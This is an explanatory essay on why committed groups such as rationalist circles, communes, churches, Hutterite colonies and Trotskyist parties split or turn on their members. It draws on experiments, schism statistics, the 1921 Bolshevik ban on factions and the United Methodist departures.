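Snow and the police cut off the United Red Army's camp, but a group can also become isolated in the middle of a city. *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 article by Ozy Brennan in the magazine *Asterisk*, describes several groups linked to the rationalist community, which formed around a series of blog posts about thinking more clearly. Brennan belongs to the community and interviewed ten people connected to such groups.

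One of them, Leverage Research, had many small teams studying psychology and other subjects. Its researchers lived together to save money and mostly socialised and dated within the group. The organisation also provided their meals and helped them through mental health crises. This was partly kindness, but many of them drifted away from everyone else they knew. Teams also kept their research secret from one another, so the healthier ones could not act as a check on the others. In the worst teams, according to Brennan, everyone was both a victim and a perpetrator. A trainer who put colleagues through a six-hour session on their mental failings might herself be losing sleep to panic attacks caused by her own sessions.

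Brennan's explanation of how isolation affects a group is similar to that in Willer and colleagues' experiments. People judge whether a belief is reasonable by looking at those around them, so if critics stay away, four people who hold it can make it seem that everybody does. When someone complained about Brent Dill, who led another of the groups, he would ask several followers to speak to that person. If three of them sided with the complainer and one with Dill, he sent the follower who sided with him.

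A group's work also seemed to matter. Leverage teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while those that spent their days analysing one another did not. One interviewee who had been in or close to a troubled group recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed selfish intentions towards one's comrades. A team can check whether its software runs, but no test can show that a person has stopped being selfish. Many rationalists also fear that AI could lead to human extinction, and Brennan thinks such high stakes can make small personal failings seem momentous.

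Brennan does not describe these groups as purity spirals, and rejects the idea that isolation explains everything. Most interviewees mainly blamed the groups' beliefs. They were also describing events in hindsight, and one suspected that rationalist groups go wrong no more often than other groups, but that their failures make better stories.

### Which strict groups spiral?

People mostly use "purity spiral" to insult their opponents, and the term can let them avoid asking whether a stricter demand is right. Many opponents of slavery moved from supporting gradual emancipation to demanding it immediately, and they may simply have thought harder about slavery. The private grades in Willer and colleagues' experiments suggest a way to tell whether people believe in a stricter standard or are competing for status. Believers should hold others to the standard even when nobody is watching, whereas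 people competing for status should relax in private. Historians can sometimes look for this difference in diaries and letters, though few people in Mori's camp would have dared to write either.

Another problem is that writers choose their cases after the fact. Haynes admits that people usually recognise a purity spiral only in its aftermath. A collection of famous collapses can't show how often strict groups spiral, for the same reason that vivid stories of sects make splits seem more common than they are.

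Purges also have more ordinary explanations, because some groups have real enemies and informers. Revolutionary France was at war with much of Europe and faced a royalist revolt, and one of its leading generals had defected in 1793. Yet executions in Paris peaked in June and July of 1794, with more than 1,300 in seven weeks, when the military position was much better than it had been a year earlier. Before the merger, the Revolutionary Left had killed two members who fled from a mountain base and could have led the police to the others. Mori's rule against leaving had a similar purpose. But he condemned people mostly for having the wrong attitude, and killing them did little to protect the camp. The threat from the police helps explain why the group was isolated and suspicious, but not why Mori demanded a personal transformation that nobody could complete.

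Many strict groups never go through a purity spiral, and strict demands may even help hold some of them together. Saint Benedict's sixth-century rule for monks let them give up extra food or sleep during Lent, but only with the abbot's approval. Benedict regarded any unapproved sacrifice as vanity. So although a monk's life could be very hard, he had little to gain by outdoing the others.

Self-criticism alone was not enough to cause a spiral either. Steinhoff found that it was well established in the Japanese student movement, and Nagata's group had held sessions before the merger, though Nagata was usually warm afterwards to the person criticized. It could turn violent elsewhere. According to de Vargas, in *What are the limits of political violence?*, one student faction killed a captured member of a rival faction in 1970 during a forced "self-criticism". Members of the Red Army faction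 who had hijacked an airliner to North Korea also went through self-criticism there, and Takazawa, in *How Japanese Student Radicals Became Juche Believers in North Korea*, found disturbing parallels with the purge. But the 1970 killing was an attack on an enemy, whereas the group in the mountains turned on its own members one after another, and each new victim had recently been one of the attackers.

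The camp combined several conditions that Benedict's monasteries or Nagata's earlier sessions lacked. Nobody could say when a member had done enough, the only judge kept changing his mind, and members had to punish others to show their own commitment. They also had no outsiders to consult. The knitters shared the open-ended standard and the pressure to take sides, but they could leave by closing their accounts. When Taylor later published his side, more than a thousand people sent him messages of support, and within two weeks he had recovered his lost income.

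This list of conditions is tentative because it comes from a few cases, most of which became known for going badly. Being able to leave protects individual members, but it may make the group smaller and more extreme. In the example of the ten sect members, people could leave whenever they liked, and their departures raised the standard for everyone else. In Mori's camp, people under suspicion could not leave, and the moderates became enforcers.

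## Group size, subgroups and everyday conflict

In a purity spiral, members treat small failings as evidence of weak belief. But people who live or work together also quarrel about chores, noise and money, and these quarrels can split a group that has no doctrine. Researchers can reproduce such everyday quarrels in a laboratory, which would be hard to do with a doctrinal dispute such as whether women can be priests.

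### Free riders and fault lines

Hart and Van Vugt wanted to know what makes members want to split, and who leaves with whom. They suspected that many splits begin with free riding, when members enjoy what a group provides without doing a fair share of the work. They also drew on the idea from management research that most groups contain "fault lines" between subgroups such as men and women or old and young.

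Fault lines between subgroups could matter in two ways. On the strong hypothesis, a group with subgroups is more likely to split once a conflict begins. On the weak hypothesis, the conflict causes the split, and the subgroups only determine where the group splits.

In the first study, 92 postgraduates imagined sharing a student house with five other people. They read either that all five were postgraduates or that two were postgraduates and three were undergraduates. They also read either that everyone got on well or that certain housemates shirked the housework and came home noisily in the early hours. When a house for three people became available nearby in the scenario, 22.9 per cent of those in the peaceful house wanted to move out with some of the others, compared with 88.6 per cent of those in the quarrelsome one.

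Sharing with undergraduates made no significant difference to how many people wanted to leave, but it greatly affected whom they chose to leave with. In the mixed house, 80 per cent chose the two other postgraduates. In the house where everyone was a postgraduate, 14 per cent chose the same two people, close to the 10 per cent expected from random choice.

The second study put 104 students in groups of six to play an investment game, each in a separate cubicle. In every round, each player received £3 and could either keep it or invest it in the group. If at least four of the six invested, everyone received a £5 bonus, so investors ended the round with £5 and free riders, who had kept their £3, ended with £8. If fewer than four invested, the investors lost their £3.

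The researchers rigged the results so that some players saw their group earn the bonus in four rounds out of six and others in only two. They also gave players false results from a questionnaire about tastes and opinions, telling some that they resembled everyone in the group and others that they resembled only two people. After six rounds, the players could stay together or split into groups of three. Of those whose group had mostly failed, 51.9 per cent wanted to split, compared with 9.6 per cent of those whose group had mostly succeeded.

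Subgroups again had no significant effect on the wish to split. But when players had to choose two partners, 84.3 per cent of those who thought they resembled two particular people chose both of them. Only 7.5 per cent of those who thought they resembled everyone chose the same pair.

These players did not know who the free riders were, so they had no firm reason to blame the other subgroup. In the last study, Hart and Van Vugt therefore showed 46 students how each member had supposedly behaved. Two members usually invested, the other three usually did not, and the group mostly failed. For half of the students, the two investors were also the two people they resembled. Of these students, 73.9 per cent wanted to split, hardly more than the 69.6 per cent in groups without subgroups, even though this arrangement should have been ideal for the strong hypothesis.

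All the students then played three more rounds with the partners they had chosen. They invested in 63 per cent of rounds before the split and 85 per cent after it. This might mean that small groups cooperate better, but the students had also picked their own partners and knew by then that others could see what they did. The design cannot separate these explanations.

In both laboratory studies, players who wanted to split had invested no more often than those who wanted to stay, so the desire to leave was not limited to players frustrated at contributing more than others. Some free riders may hold back because they expect others to do the same, and may be willing to contribute in a group they trust.

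Subgroups may also do more harm than the weak hypothesis suggests. In the second study, players who thought they resembled only two of the others invested in 57 per cent of rounds, compared with 73 per cent for players who thought they resembled everyone. In a real group, lower contributions would lead to more failures, and failures made people want to split. The experiment could not show this chain because the researchers had set the outcomes in advance.

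A shared taste in films is also a shallow basis for a subgroup. Hart and Van Vugt suggest that the strong hypothesis might hold where several divisions line up, as in a house shared by three women studying psychology and three men studying economics. The second Icarian schism followed a division of this kind, between young reformers and their elders.

### Which side members take

The anthropologist Wayne Zachary observed the 34 members of a karate club for two years and watched the club divide along social lines. Its administrator and instructor fell out over the price of lessons, and the instructor eventually left and started a new club, taking about half of the members with him. Zachary's 1977 study includes a map of the friendships between members and estimates of their strength.

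*Community structure in social and biological networks* later used the map to test a method for finding clusters of friends. The method removes the friendships that connect clusters to each other. It finds the shortest chain of friends between every two members, removes the friendship that the most chains pass through, and repeats both steps until the network breaks into separate clusters. In the karate club, the first two clusters matched the two sides for 33 of the 34 members, although the method used no information about what anyone thought of the fees.

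Friendship could predict which side members took for several reasons. Members might have followed their friends, persuaded one another, or befriended people who already agreed with them. The disagreement also developed while Zachary was observing the club, so it may have ended some friendships and started others.

The map is better evidence of where the club would split than of whether it would. Almost any network of friends can be divided along a line that few friendships cross, and most clubs never split along that line. The karate club fits the weak fault line hypothesis in this respect, because the dispute over fees set off the split and existing ties largely decided which side each member joined.

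### Why larger groups have more quarrels

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Each person can form a pair with *n* − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Ten people make 45 pairs, and 150 people make 11,175. If each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious quarrel in any year, a group of 10 would have about one every 22 years, while a group of 150 would have about eleven a year.

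This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because people in a large group hardly deal with most of the others. It is more realistic when everyone has to agree before the group can act. In *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, Alberti (2014) describes the archaeologist Gregory Johnson's theory of this problem. Johnson used the term "scalar stress" for the conflict that grows with a group's size, and he drew on studies of decision-making in small groups. An extra member may bring useful knowledge, but beyond about six decision-makers, communication becomes difficult and decisions get worse.

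In Johnson's theory, a group under this kind of stress can either split or reorganise into small units that each reach agreement and then send their view up to the next level. Thirty-six people deciding together make 630 pairs. If they form six units of six, and each unit sends one person to a council, only 105 pairs have to reach agreement: 15 in each of the six units and 15 on the council.

In South America, villages organized into subgroups seem able to grow larger. Yanomama villages tend to split once they have more than about 200 people, while those of the Kayapó, whose society consists of nested segments, reach 600 to 800. But these subgroups may also create the divisions along which a group later splits.

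The size a group can reach also depends on how it handles disputes. *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* uses homicide rates among hunter-gatherers as a measure of stress within communities. It estimates that only about 50 people can live together if they have no formal way to manage conflict. At that size, homicide accounts for half of all adult deaths. Homicide is a crude measure of everyday friction, though, since many communities quarrel bitterly without anyone being killed.

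### How Hutterite colonies divide

The Hutterites are a Christian group founded in Moravia in 1528. They own all their property in common, and most live in farming colonies in western Canada and the northern United States. Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies* reports 58,392 Hutterites in 544 colonies in 2024, or about 107 per colony.

Hutterites have a standard procedure for everyday disputes. According to Peaceful Societies, members first speak directly to the person they disagree with. If that fails, a preacher or another member steps in. A serious case goes before the whole church, where the offender can ask for forgiveness. Someone who refuses to repent may have to eat alone for a time, and the others will not shake that person's hand. Colonies seldom expel anyone, because Hutterites believe that those who leave face eternal damnation.

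They also limit the size of each colony by dividing it. *The Hutterites*, a chapter on their history and law, explains that a colony starts saving for the division when it is founded. When it approaches 150 members, it starts planning a "daughter" colony. (The Hutterites' own website, in *A New Venture*, gives the figure as about 140.) The colony needs permission from its *Leut*, one of the three branches of the church. It then buys land and builds on it, and it often appoints a second minister so that each half has one. About half of the members move, the two colonies divide the assets, and both begin saving for the next division.

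In one branch, the Lehrerleut, members cast lots to decide who will go. The other branches decide by discussion and mutual consent. Either way, every member has a place in a working colony with the same beliefs. Members who don't yet know which half they will join also have a reason to make sure the assets are divided fairly.

A lottery also keeps the division from following friendships or opinions. When the karate club split, the members of each new club were already close and had taken the same side in the dispute. A colony that divides by lot puts some friends and some rivals in each half, so neither half starts out with only one side of an old dispute.

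This is why a planned division is not a schism, even though part of the group leaves together and forms a new colony. The daughter colony accepts the same doctrine, belongs to the same church and has had help from its parent to pay for the move, so it is not a rival. Members who leave on their own have no right to a share of the property.

The Hutterites have had real schisms too. In the early nineteenth century, while living in what is now Ukraine, they divided over whether to keep holding property in common, and gave up the practice in 1819. In 1992 the Schmiedeleut, another of the three branches, split in two. Between 2009 and 2024 the number of their colonies grew by about 9 per cent, compared with nearly 13 per cent for the Dariusleut and 16.5 per cent for the Lehrerleut. Anabaptist World reports a suggestion that lasting disillusionment over the schism may be one reason for the slower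 growth. Dividing colonies on time does not protect a church from disputes about property or leadership that involve many colonies at once.

### Is there a right size for a community?

Alberti used Hutterite records to estimate the size at which scalar stress becomes critical. The data give the populations of colonies when they divided, which in a few cases exceeded 200, and of colonies just after a division, most of which had fewer than 110 people. Alberti treated division as a sign of critical stress and fitted a curve to the data:

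*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(18.636 − 0.147*n*))

Here *n* is the number of people and *p* is the probability that stress is critical. On this curve, the probability is 4 per cent for a colony of 105 people, about 50 per cent for 127 and 99 per cent for 158.

These figures do not show the size at which Hutterites could no longer get along, because colonies plan to divide at around 140 or 150 people and the records show when they carried out that policy. The figure of 127 is also roughly halfway between the typical sizes before and after a division, so a different rule about when to divide would have produced a different "critical" size, whatever the members felt about one another.

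The policy may still reflect experience of quarrels. Alberti cites a colony leader who said that people become strangers to one another when a colony grows too large. But the Minneapolis Fed's *Color Them Plain but Successful* offers a more practical explanation, that a colony's size depends on how many workers its farm and other businesses need. Both could be true, since a colony with too few jobs for its young adults would probably also have more quarrels.

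Many people connect the Hutterites' limit with "Dunbar's number", psychologist Robin Dunbar's theory that human groups have a natural limit of about 150 people. Primate species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups, and Dunbar extended this trend to humans to get the number. *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed* objects that later studies often found no significant relationship between neocortex and group size. The studies that did find one offer limited support because most reused the same brain data.

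Dunbar later worked on a more direct comparison of Hutterite colonies, Israeli kibbutzim and nineteenth-century utopian communities in America. Communities of about 50, 150 and 500 people were more common than those of other sizes and tended to last longer, though nobody has explained why these sizes should work better. Religious belief also seemed to hold larger communities together longer than secular ideology did. The link between size and survival is hard to interpret, because successful communities attract members and failing ones lose them. A favourable size also did not always prevent a split, since the Icarians at Nauvoo had about 500 members the year before theirs.

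### From student houses to ruling groups

The students in the experiments were strangers with no common cause, and they gave up nothing by leaving. Hart and Van Vugt expect a shared history to make real groups less likely to split, because members care about the group or fear retaliation. But they also expect loyalty to subgroups to be much stronger outside the laboratory, which could make large groups split faster. The percentages from the experiments therefore cannot be used to predict how often a party or a commune would break up.

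The students could also only stay together or split, whereas a real group might punish or expel its free riders. In later experiments that offered more choices, participants still preferred splitting to leaving on their own or appointing a leader, perhaps because a split left everyone free to make their own decisions.

Hart and Van Vugt think free riding matters less in parties and churches, where they expect disputes over opinions to cause most splits. In a commune, free riding is harder to separate from disputes over opinions, because a member who avoids shared work is also failing to practise what the commune believes. A complaint about the washing-up can then become an accusation that the member rejects the commune's beliefs.

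A ruling group of five people has 10 pairs, and one of ten has 45. Both groups are far smaller than a Hutterite colony, or even the 50 hunter-gatherers who can live together without formal ways to manage conflict. Size alone should cause them little trouble, and members can easily see who is doing the work. But ten people who must all agree on every decision are above Johnson's limit of about six. They could form two committees of five, but each committee could become a faction.

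## Central control, bans on factions and the cost of leaving

Leaders who fear that a committee will become a faction can ban factions or move the committee's decisions to the centre. Either step might hold a group together by making it hard for opponents to organise, but it might also give people who only disagreed with a policy a reason to leave. Famous cases support both views, so a useful starting point is a count that includes groups that did not split.

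### Schism rates in American churches

Sutton and Chaves (2004), in *Explaining Schism in American Protestant Denominations, 1890–1990*, followed 178 denominations, national bodies that each link many local congregations. The sample includes nearly every Baptist, Lutheran, Methodist and Presbyterian or Reformed denomination that existed in the United States between 1890 and 1990 and had at least 1,000 members at some point. The year-by-year records of these denominations cover 9,358 denomination-years and include 68 schisms.

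Dividing 68 by 9,358 gives a yearly rate of about 0.7 per cent, or about seven schisms per thousand denominations. At this rate, a denomination would have roughly an even chance of splitting at least once in a century. (Its chance of getting through one year without a schism is 0.9927, and 0.9927 to the power of 100 is about 0.48.) Those who left stayed close to their old doctrine. In all 68 schisms, the breakaway group kept its religious identity, so breakaway Methodists, for example, still called themselves Methodists.

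Every denomination contains some disagreement, so disagreement alone cannot explain why a church splits in one decade and not another. Sutton and Chaves proposed that schisms follow attempts by national leaders to extend their control. The National Baptist Convention, for example, split in 1915 after it tried to tighten its control over its publishing board. Merging denominations or founding a national body over independent congregations also puts congregations under a new authority.

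Their final statistical model gives two formulas for the yearly rate of schism, *r*, where *t* is the number of years since the last major event in a denomination's history:

- After a founding or a merger: *r* = exp(−6.180 − 0.451 × ln *t*)
- After a schism: *r* = exp(−7.833 + 0.105 × ln *t*)

Here exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets, and ln is the natural logarithm. One year after the event, *t* is 1 and ln *t* is 0, so only the first number in each bracket matters. The rate is then 0.0021 after a founding or merger, about five times the rate of 0.0004 after a schism. Over the following years, the rate after a founding or merger falls because 0.451 has a minus sign before it, while the rate after a schism rises slightly because 0.105 has a plus sign.

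| Years since the event | Schisms per 10,000 denomination-years after a founding or merger | Schisms per 10,000 denomination-years after a schism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 |

The gap closes after about 20 years, roughly one generation. Sutton and Chaves suggest that the adults who resent a new authority either break away or are replaced by people who grew up with it. A schism may make another one less likely for a while because it separates people who were in conflict.

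All the rates in the table are below the average of 0.7 per cent because the formulas leave out the effect of size and so describe a church of only 1,000 members. In the full model, ten times as many members means about 2.7 times as many schisms, so a church of 100,000 would have about seven times the rates in the table. It is unclear whether large churches split more often because their members are more varied or because their leaders find them harder to control.

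Denominations that belonged to the National Council of Churches, a liberal federation, or to its predecessor split about 70 per cent less often than comparable denominations outside it. Belonging to a conservative federation made no difference, so Sutton and Chaves credit the liberal churches' tolerance of disagreement rather than membership in a federation. But the sample left out the kinds of church that made up most of the conservative federations.

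The evidence that mergers cause splits is weaker than the formulas suggest. When the model treated mergers separately from foundings, it estimated a *lower* rate of splits just after a merger, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish mergers from foundings. The final model therefore treats them alike. The high early rate of splits may be mostly due to the fragility of newly founded organisations.

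Central control made no clear difference either. Some denominations had bishops, some had councils above the congregations, and in others each congregation governed itself. Churches with bishops had an estimated 30 per cent fewer schisms than self-governing ones, but the margin of error runs from about 70 per cent fewer to 55 per cent more. The sample also excludes the most centralised churches, such as the Catholic and Orthodox churches, and Sutton and Chaves think including them would probably have shown that centralisation reduces schism.

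### The Methodists and slavery

American Methodists had disagreed about slavery since they organised as a church in 1784. In 1816 their General Conference, the church's national governing body, adopted a compromise that barred slaveholders from church office in states where the law allowed them to free their slaves. By 1844 James Andrew, a bishop from Georgia, had acquired slaves through inheritance and marriage. Georgia did not allow him to free them, so he had not broken the 1816 rule, but the conference resolved that he should step down anyway. Southern delegates negotiated a separation and formed the Methodist Episcopal Church, South, in 1845.

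Sutton and Chaves argue that the conference's new attempt to impose its authority on the question triggered the split. The disagreement itself was sixty years old, so it cannot have been the immediate cause.

That explanation is incomplete, because the church had already lost members who opposed slavery. In the 1830s the bishops and the General Conference tried to stop abolitionists from raising the subject. In 1843, according to Christian History's *Broken Churches, Broken Nation*, 22 ministers and 6,000 members who opposed slavery left to form the Wesleyan Methodist Church. The leaders lost these abolitionists while tolerating slaveholders, then lost the South when they acted against one. By 1844 both sides were demanding that the national church take a position, and any decision about Andrew would probably have driven one of them out.

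The Protestant Episcopal Church also had members in both North and South, but it did not split over slavery before the Civil War. Its bishops had more independent power than Methodist bishops and used it to keep slavery off the church's agenda. In 1834 a mob wrecked the New York church of Peter Williams, a Black priest and abolitionist. His bishop responded by telling him to resign from his post in the American Anti-Slavery Society. Central control may well have preserved the church's unity while harming members such as Williams.

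### What large churches can show about small groups

Denominations are only partly comparable to communes and ruling committees. A denomination's congregations already have members, money and a pastor, so the leader of a schism only has to persuade them to change allegiance. A committee of ten has no such ready-made units. The effect of size also cannot hold for very small groups, because the model implausibly predicts only one schism in about 3,600 years for a newly founded group of ten people.

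The figures show that people with strong convictions can live with serious disagreement for decades, and that groups are most likely to split in the years after their founding. Sutton and Chaves suspect that central control provokes similar resistance in parties, unions and social movements, which also depend on their members' voluntary commitment. They did not test this, but there is a good deal of evidence from revolutionary parties.

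### Democratic centralism

Vanguard parties let members argue before a decision but require them to carry it out afterwards, a rule known as democratic centralism.

*Freedom to Criticise and Unity of Action* (Lenin, 1906) illustrates the principle with elections to the Duma, the new Russian parliament. Before the campaign, any member could criticise the party's decision to take part. Once the campaign began, nobody could call for a boycott or even criticise the decision, because this might lose the party votes. Outside such periods, Lenin wanted members to be free to criticise congress decisions in public as well as at party meetings. The Mensheviks, who then controlled the party's central committee, wanted tighter limits on public criticism. Lenin was in the minority, so he had more to gain from a right to criticise.

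Members can argue again once an election campaign ends, but many decisions have no such end point. If a party adopts a theory of what the Soviet Union was, or decides to work inside a larger party for decades, its leaders can always say that the action is still under way and that criticism would disrupt it. Under the principle, dissenters then get one hearing and must comply with the decision indefinitely.

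The meaning of "democratic centralism" has also changed. Lih's *Fortunes of a formula* (2013) traces the term to late 1905, when the Mensheviks adopted it and the Bolsheviks soon followed. Both used it mainly for elections from below, the right to recall officials and open discussion, which were possible only while the tsar's police let the party work openly. Lih found just one use of the term in Lenin's writings between 1907 and 1920. When Lenin took it up again, his party was governing a country in civil war, and he soon used it mainly for discipline. In 1920 the Communist International, the organisation of communist parties led from Moscow, required its member parties to accept "iron discipline bordering on military discipline". Socialist groups that practise democratic centralism today mostly take their version from the Communist International, according to Riddell's *Party Organization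 in Lenin's Comintern* (2020).

### The ban on factions of 1921

In March 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base rebelled against the Bolshevik government, while the party was divided over the role of trade unions. That month the party's tenth congress passed the resolution *On Party Unity*. It ordered every group within the party that had its own platform to dissolve at once, on pain of immediate expulsion. It also allowed a joint meeting of the party's senior bodies to expel a member of the central committee by a two-thirds vote.

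The resolution allowed criticism and promised regular pamphlets for discussion. But members had to put their criticisms to the whole party as individuals, without first agreeing on them as a group. One delegate proposed an amendment saying that members could discuss disputed points at general meetings and in the press, but the congress rejected it, according to the editors' notes to Lenin's works.

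People who want to change a party's policy have to find others who agree, settle on a common proposal and support the same candidates, which makes them a faction. A party that allows criticism but bans factions therefore gives dissenters no practical way to change its policy, so they can either stop objecting or leave.

The Workers' Opposition wanted trade unions to run industry. The congress that banned factions also elected two of the group's supporters to the central committee, including Alexander Shliapnikov. He kept criticising the party's policies, and in August 1921 the leadership came within one vote of expelling him. In 1922 he and 21 others appealed to the Communist International. The party's next congress, in *On Certain Members of the Former Workers' Opposition* (1922), conceded that the appeal had not broken party discipline but condemned the group for continuing to meet as a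 faction. It expelled two members and threatened to expel Shliapnikov, Sergei Medvedev and Alexandra Kollontai if they persisted.

Founding a rival party was hardly possible because the government was suppressing the remaining socialist parties. Kollontai gave up open opposition and became a diplomat. Shliapnikov and Medvedev died in Stalin's purges in 1937.

The Bolsheviks had some reason to think they needed discipline, because they faced rebellion, famine and hostile foreign governments. Lih considers strict discipline "just about inevitable" for a party in their position. Stalin's rivals still formed several opposition groups in the few years after the ban, but none broke away with part of the ruling party, and the leadership defeated them by expulsion, exile and eventually execution.

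### Why Trotskyist groups keep splitting

One of those oppositions followed Leon Trotsky, who founded the Fourth International in 1938 as a rival to the Communist International. Trotskyist parties kept democratic centralism but never had the backing of a state. A member who loses an argument can leave and start another group.

John Kelly, a professor of industrial relations, estimated that there were 23 Trotskyist internationals and 22 British Trotskyist groups in 2017, as Høgsbjerg notes in *Trotskyology*. The British groups had about 9,500 members between them. In 2022 Kelly found 32 rival internationals and 21 competing British groups, according to *The Prophet's Children*, Blackledge's (2024) review of Kelly's two books on the subject.

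Kelly's *Contemporary Trotskyism* treats Trotskyist groups as part party, part social movement and part sect. As sects, they defend a doctrine they believe will eventually bring success, and disputes over how to read Trotsky and Lenin have divided them into seven families. Kelly argues that the doctrine also makes them fail, because it leads them to misjudge ordinary politics, and that each group then blames the others for failures that come from beliefs they share.

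Blackledge objects that there is no single Trotskyist doctrine. Trotsky's predictions about capitalism and the Soviet Union proved wrong soon after his death, and his followers disagreed about which of his ideas to keep. Some groups kept the failed predictions, while others revised them and won influence in trade unions and campaigns. A supposedly shared doctrine cannot explain why the groups turned out so differently.

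The objection works well against Kelly's general verdict on Trotskyism but less well against the explanation of splits, because groups that start from the same texts and revise them differently have plenty to split over. Kelly's definition of the doctrine also includes belief in a democratic centralist party, so it is hard to tell whether these groups split because of their theory or because of how they organise.

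A simpler explanation is that these groups are too small to test their disagreements. Høgsbjerg quotes the Trotskyist writer Alex Callinicos, who argued that a group with no influence on events cannot settle a dispute by trying out a policy, so its members see little reason not to break away. A governing party can at least see whether its policies work. Trotsky also told his French followers in 1931 that a split was sometimes the lesser evil, because a smaller but more united group could succeed if its policy was correct. Members who believe this will not worry much about losing numbers.

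Few of these writers are neutral. Høgsbjerg wrote in a journal linked to the Socialist Workers Party, one of the largest British groups. Blackledge defends the tradition's better side, and Kelly once belonged to the Communist Party of Great Britain.

### The Committee for a Workers' International, 2018–2019

The Committee for a Workers' International (CWI), founded in 1974, linked Trotskyist groups in about 40 countries. Its world congress elected an international executive committee, which chose a smaller secretariat in London to run the organisation day to day. Peter Taaffe, who also led the Socialist Party in England and Wales, was the dominant figure in the secretariat.

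In 2018 the secretariat accused the Irish section of neglecting trade unions and giving in to "identity politics" in its campaigns for women's and LGBT rights. When the executive committee met in November, most members sided with the Irish section. Taaffe's side formed a faction. Its opponents denied being one, so they became known as the Non-Faction Faction. The committee unanimously agreed to debate the issues for a year, meet again in August 2019 and hold a world congress in January 2020.

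This was close to textbook democratic centralism, with a period of free debate and a date for the vote. But in April the secretariat's majority announced that it wanted to overturn the timetable, according to the Non-Faction Faction's *The world at a crucial conjuncture* (2019). On 21 July a special conference of the Socialist Party voted 173 to 35 to sponsor an international conference to "reconstitute" the CWI, and that conference took place within days.

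Socialist Alternative's *Bureaucratic Coup Will Not Stop CWI Majority* (2019), a statement by the other side, claims the debate ended early because the secretariat refused to take part in any meeting that might vote it out of office. It also reports that Taaffe's side had a majority in only seven of 45 countries and that the Socialist Party expelled more than a hundred members who supported the international majority.

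Democratic centralism requires the minority to submit, but both sides called themselves the majority. Taaffe's opponents had won the vote on the elected committee and held most of the national sections. The refounded CWI claimed to represent most of the membership, and accused the Irish leaders of breaking with democratic centralism first. The congress could have settled the matter only if both sides had still recognised its authority.

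Taaffe's side ran the international's headquarters and website, so it had no reason to feel unheard. It left because it expected to lose, and it gave up little by leaving. Demarty (2019), in *Taaffe expels his majority*, reports that Taaffe's side apparently kept all of the international's assets, because the secretariat controlled the bank accounts. The majority had to build a new headquarters from nothing. Demarty, writing for a rival group's newspaper, estimated that Taaffe's CWI had kept at most 2,000 of some 3,000 members.

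Besides who would run the organisation, the two sides disagreed about how socialists should work in women's movements, though Demarty thinks Taaffe had often made the same compromises that he now condemned. The Spanish section left in spring 2019, and the majority renamed itself International Socialist Alternative in February 2020 (Irish Left Archive, *International Socialist Alternative*). Flakin (2019), in *The Split in the CWI*, counted at least five tendencies descended from the same British parent.

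### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that people unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice.

When exit is easy, the people who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Hirschman's example was a poor state school whose most demanding parents move their children to private schools. But a threat to leave also makes leaders listen. Hirschman thought voice works best when people can leave but are reluctant to, and he called this reluctance loyalty.

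A ban on factions changes whether dissenters stay or leave, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a group of dissenters values living under its own policy at 100 units. If they leave, they get that policy but incur an exit cost of *C*, so leaving is worth 100 − *C*. If they stay and argue, they have a probability *p* of winning, so staying is worth 100*p*. They stay if 100*p* is greater than 100 − *C*, or equivalently if *C* is greater than 100(1 − *p*).

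If dissenters have a 30 per cent chance of winning, an exit cost of just over 70 is enough to keep them in. If a ban on factions reduces that chance to zero, the exit cost has to exceed 100. A ban therefore holds a group together only if the exit cost is high. It was extremely high for a Bolshevik in 1922 and is low for a British Trotskyist, which may be one reason why similar rules preserved a single party in Russia and produced dozens of small ones elsewhere.

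The calculation is incomplete because dissenters may value the group itself or find their chances hard to judge. People who can neither leave nor win by argument may also fight in other ways, as the Icarian minority did when it took the majority to court.

### The United Methodist departures, 2019–2023

The cost of leaving a group is usually hard to observe, but the United Methodist Church set a price for leaving. The northern and southern Methodists reunited in 1939, and a further merger created the present church in 1968. Its congregations hold their property in trust for the denomination, so one that leaves would normally lose its building.

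By 2019 the church had been arguing about homosexuality for decades. In February of that year, a special General Conference voted by 438 to 384 to keep its bans on same-sex weddings and on ordaining clergy in same-sex relationships, and to enforce them more strictly. It also gave congregations in the United States until the end of 2023 to leave with their property over the issue. At least two-thirds of the members voting had to agree. The congregation then had to pay:

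- any contributions to the denomination that it still owed for the previous twelve months
- another twelve months of contributions
- its share of the money the church would need to cover future pensions

Suppose a congregation with no arrears contributes $20,000 a year, and its share of the pension shortfall is $60,000. It could leave and keep a $1 million building for $80,000. Without the special provision, it would have lost the building by leaving. Some regional conferences added charges, which in a few places came to half the property's value.

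More than 7,600 congregations left under these terms, about a quarter of all United Methodist congregations in the United States. Many joined the Global Methodist Church, which conservatives launched in 2022, and others became independent.

Campbell (2023), in *Conflict and Crisis in American Methodism*, asks whether the reasons for the split of 1844 can help explain the one after 2019. Both followed a vote by the General Conference to impose its authority on a question that had divided the church for decades. In 1844 the losing side left, but most of the congregations that left after 2019 were conservative, and their side had won the vote. Many liberal clergy and regional leaders had said they would not obey the rules, and conservatives doubted that the church would enforce them. A central body can therefore lose people who support its decisions if they don't expect it to enforce them.

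The departures also changed the balance of opinion among those who stayed. In 2024 the General Conference lifted the ban on gay clergy by 692 votes to 51. Opinion among American delegates had been shifting before then, but the loss of so many conservatives removed much of the remaining opposition, as Hirschman's account of exit predicts. Within weeks, the church in Ivory Coast, which had more than a million members, voted to leave. The 2024 conference also approved a plan to let each region of the world set more of its own rules, and the regional conferences ratified it in 2025. The whole church should now have to agree on fewer questions.

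The same conference set the lower price and passed the stricter rules, so their effects on the American departures are hard to separate. The deadline may also have hurried congregations that would otherwise have waited. Comparing regions with different charges does not solve the problem, because the most expensive regions tended to be liberal ones where fewer congregations wanted to leave.

The special terms expired at the end of 2023, and the 2024 conference did not renew them. Congregations that have stayed since then may accept the new rules, or they may be staying only to keep their buildings.

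## What holds committed groups together

Many groups hold together for generations without putting a price on leaving, and the simplest explanation is that their members want the same thing.

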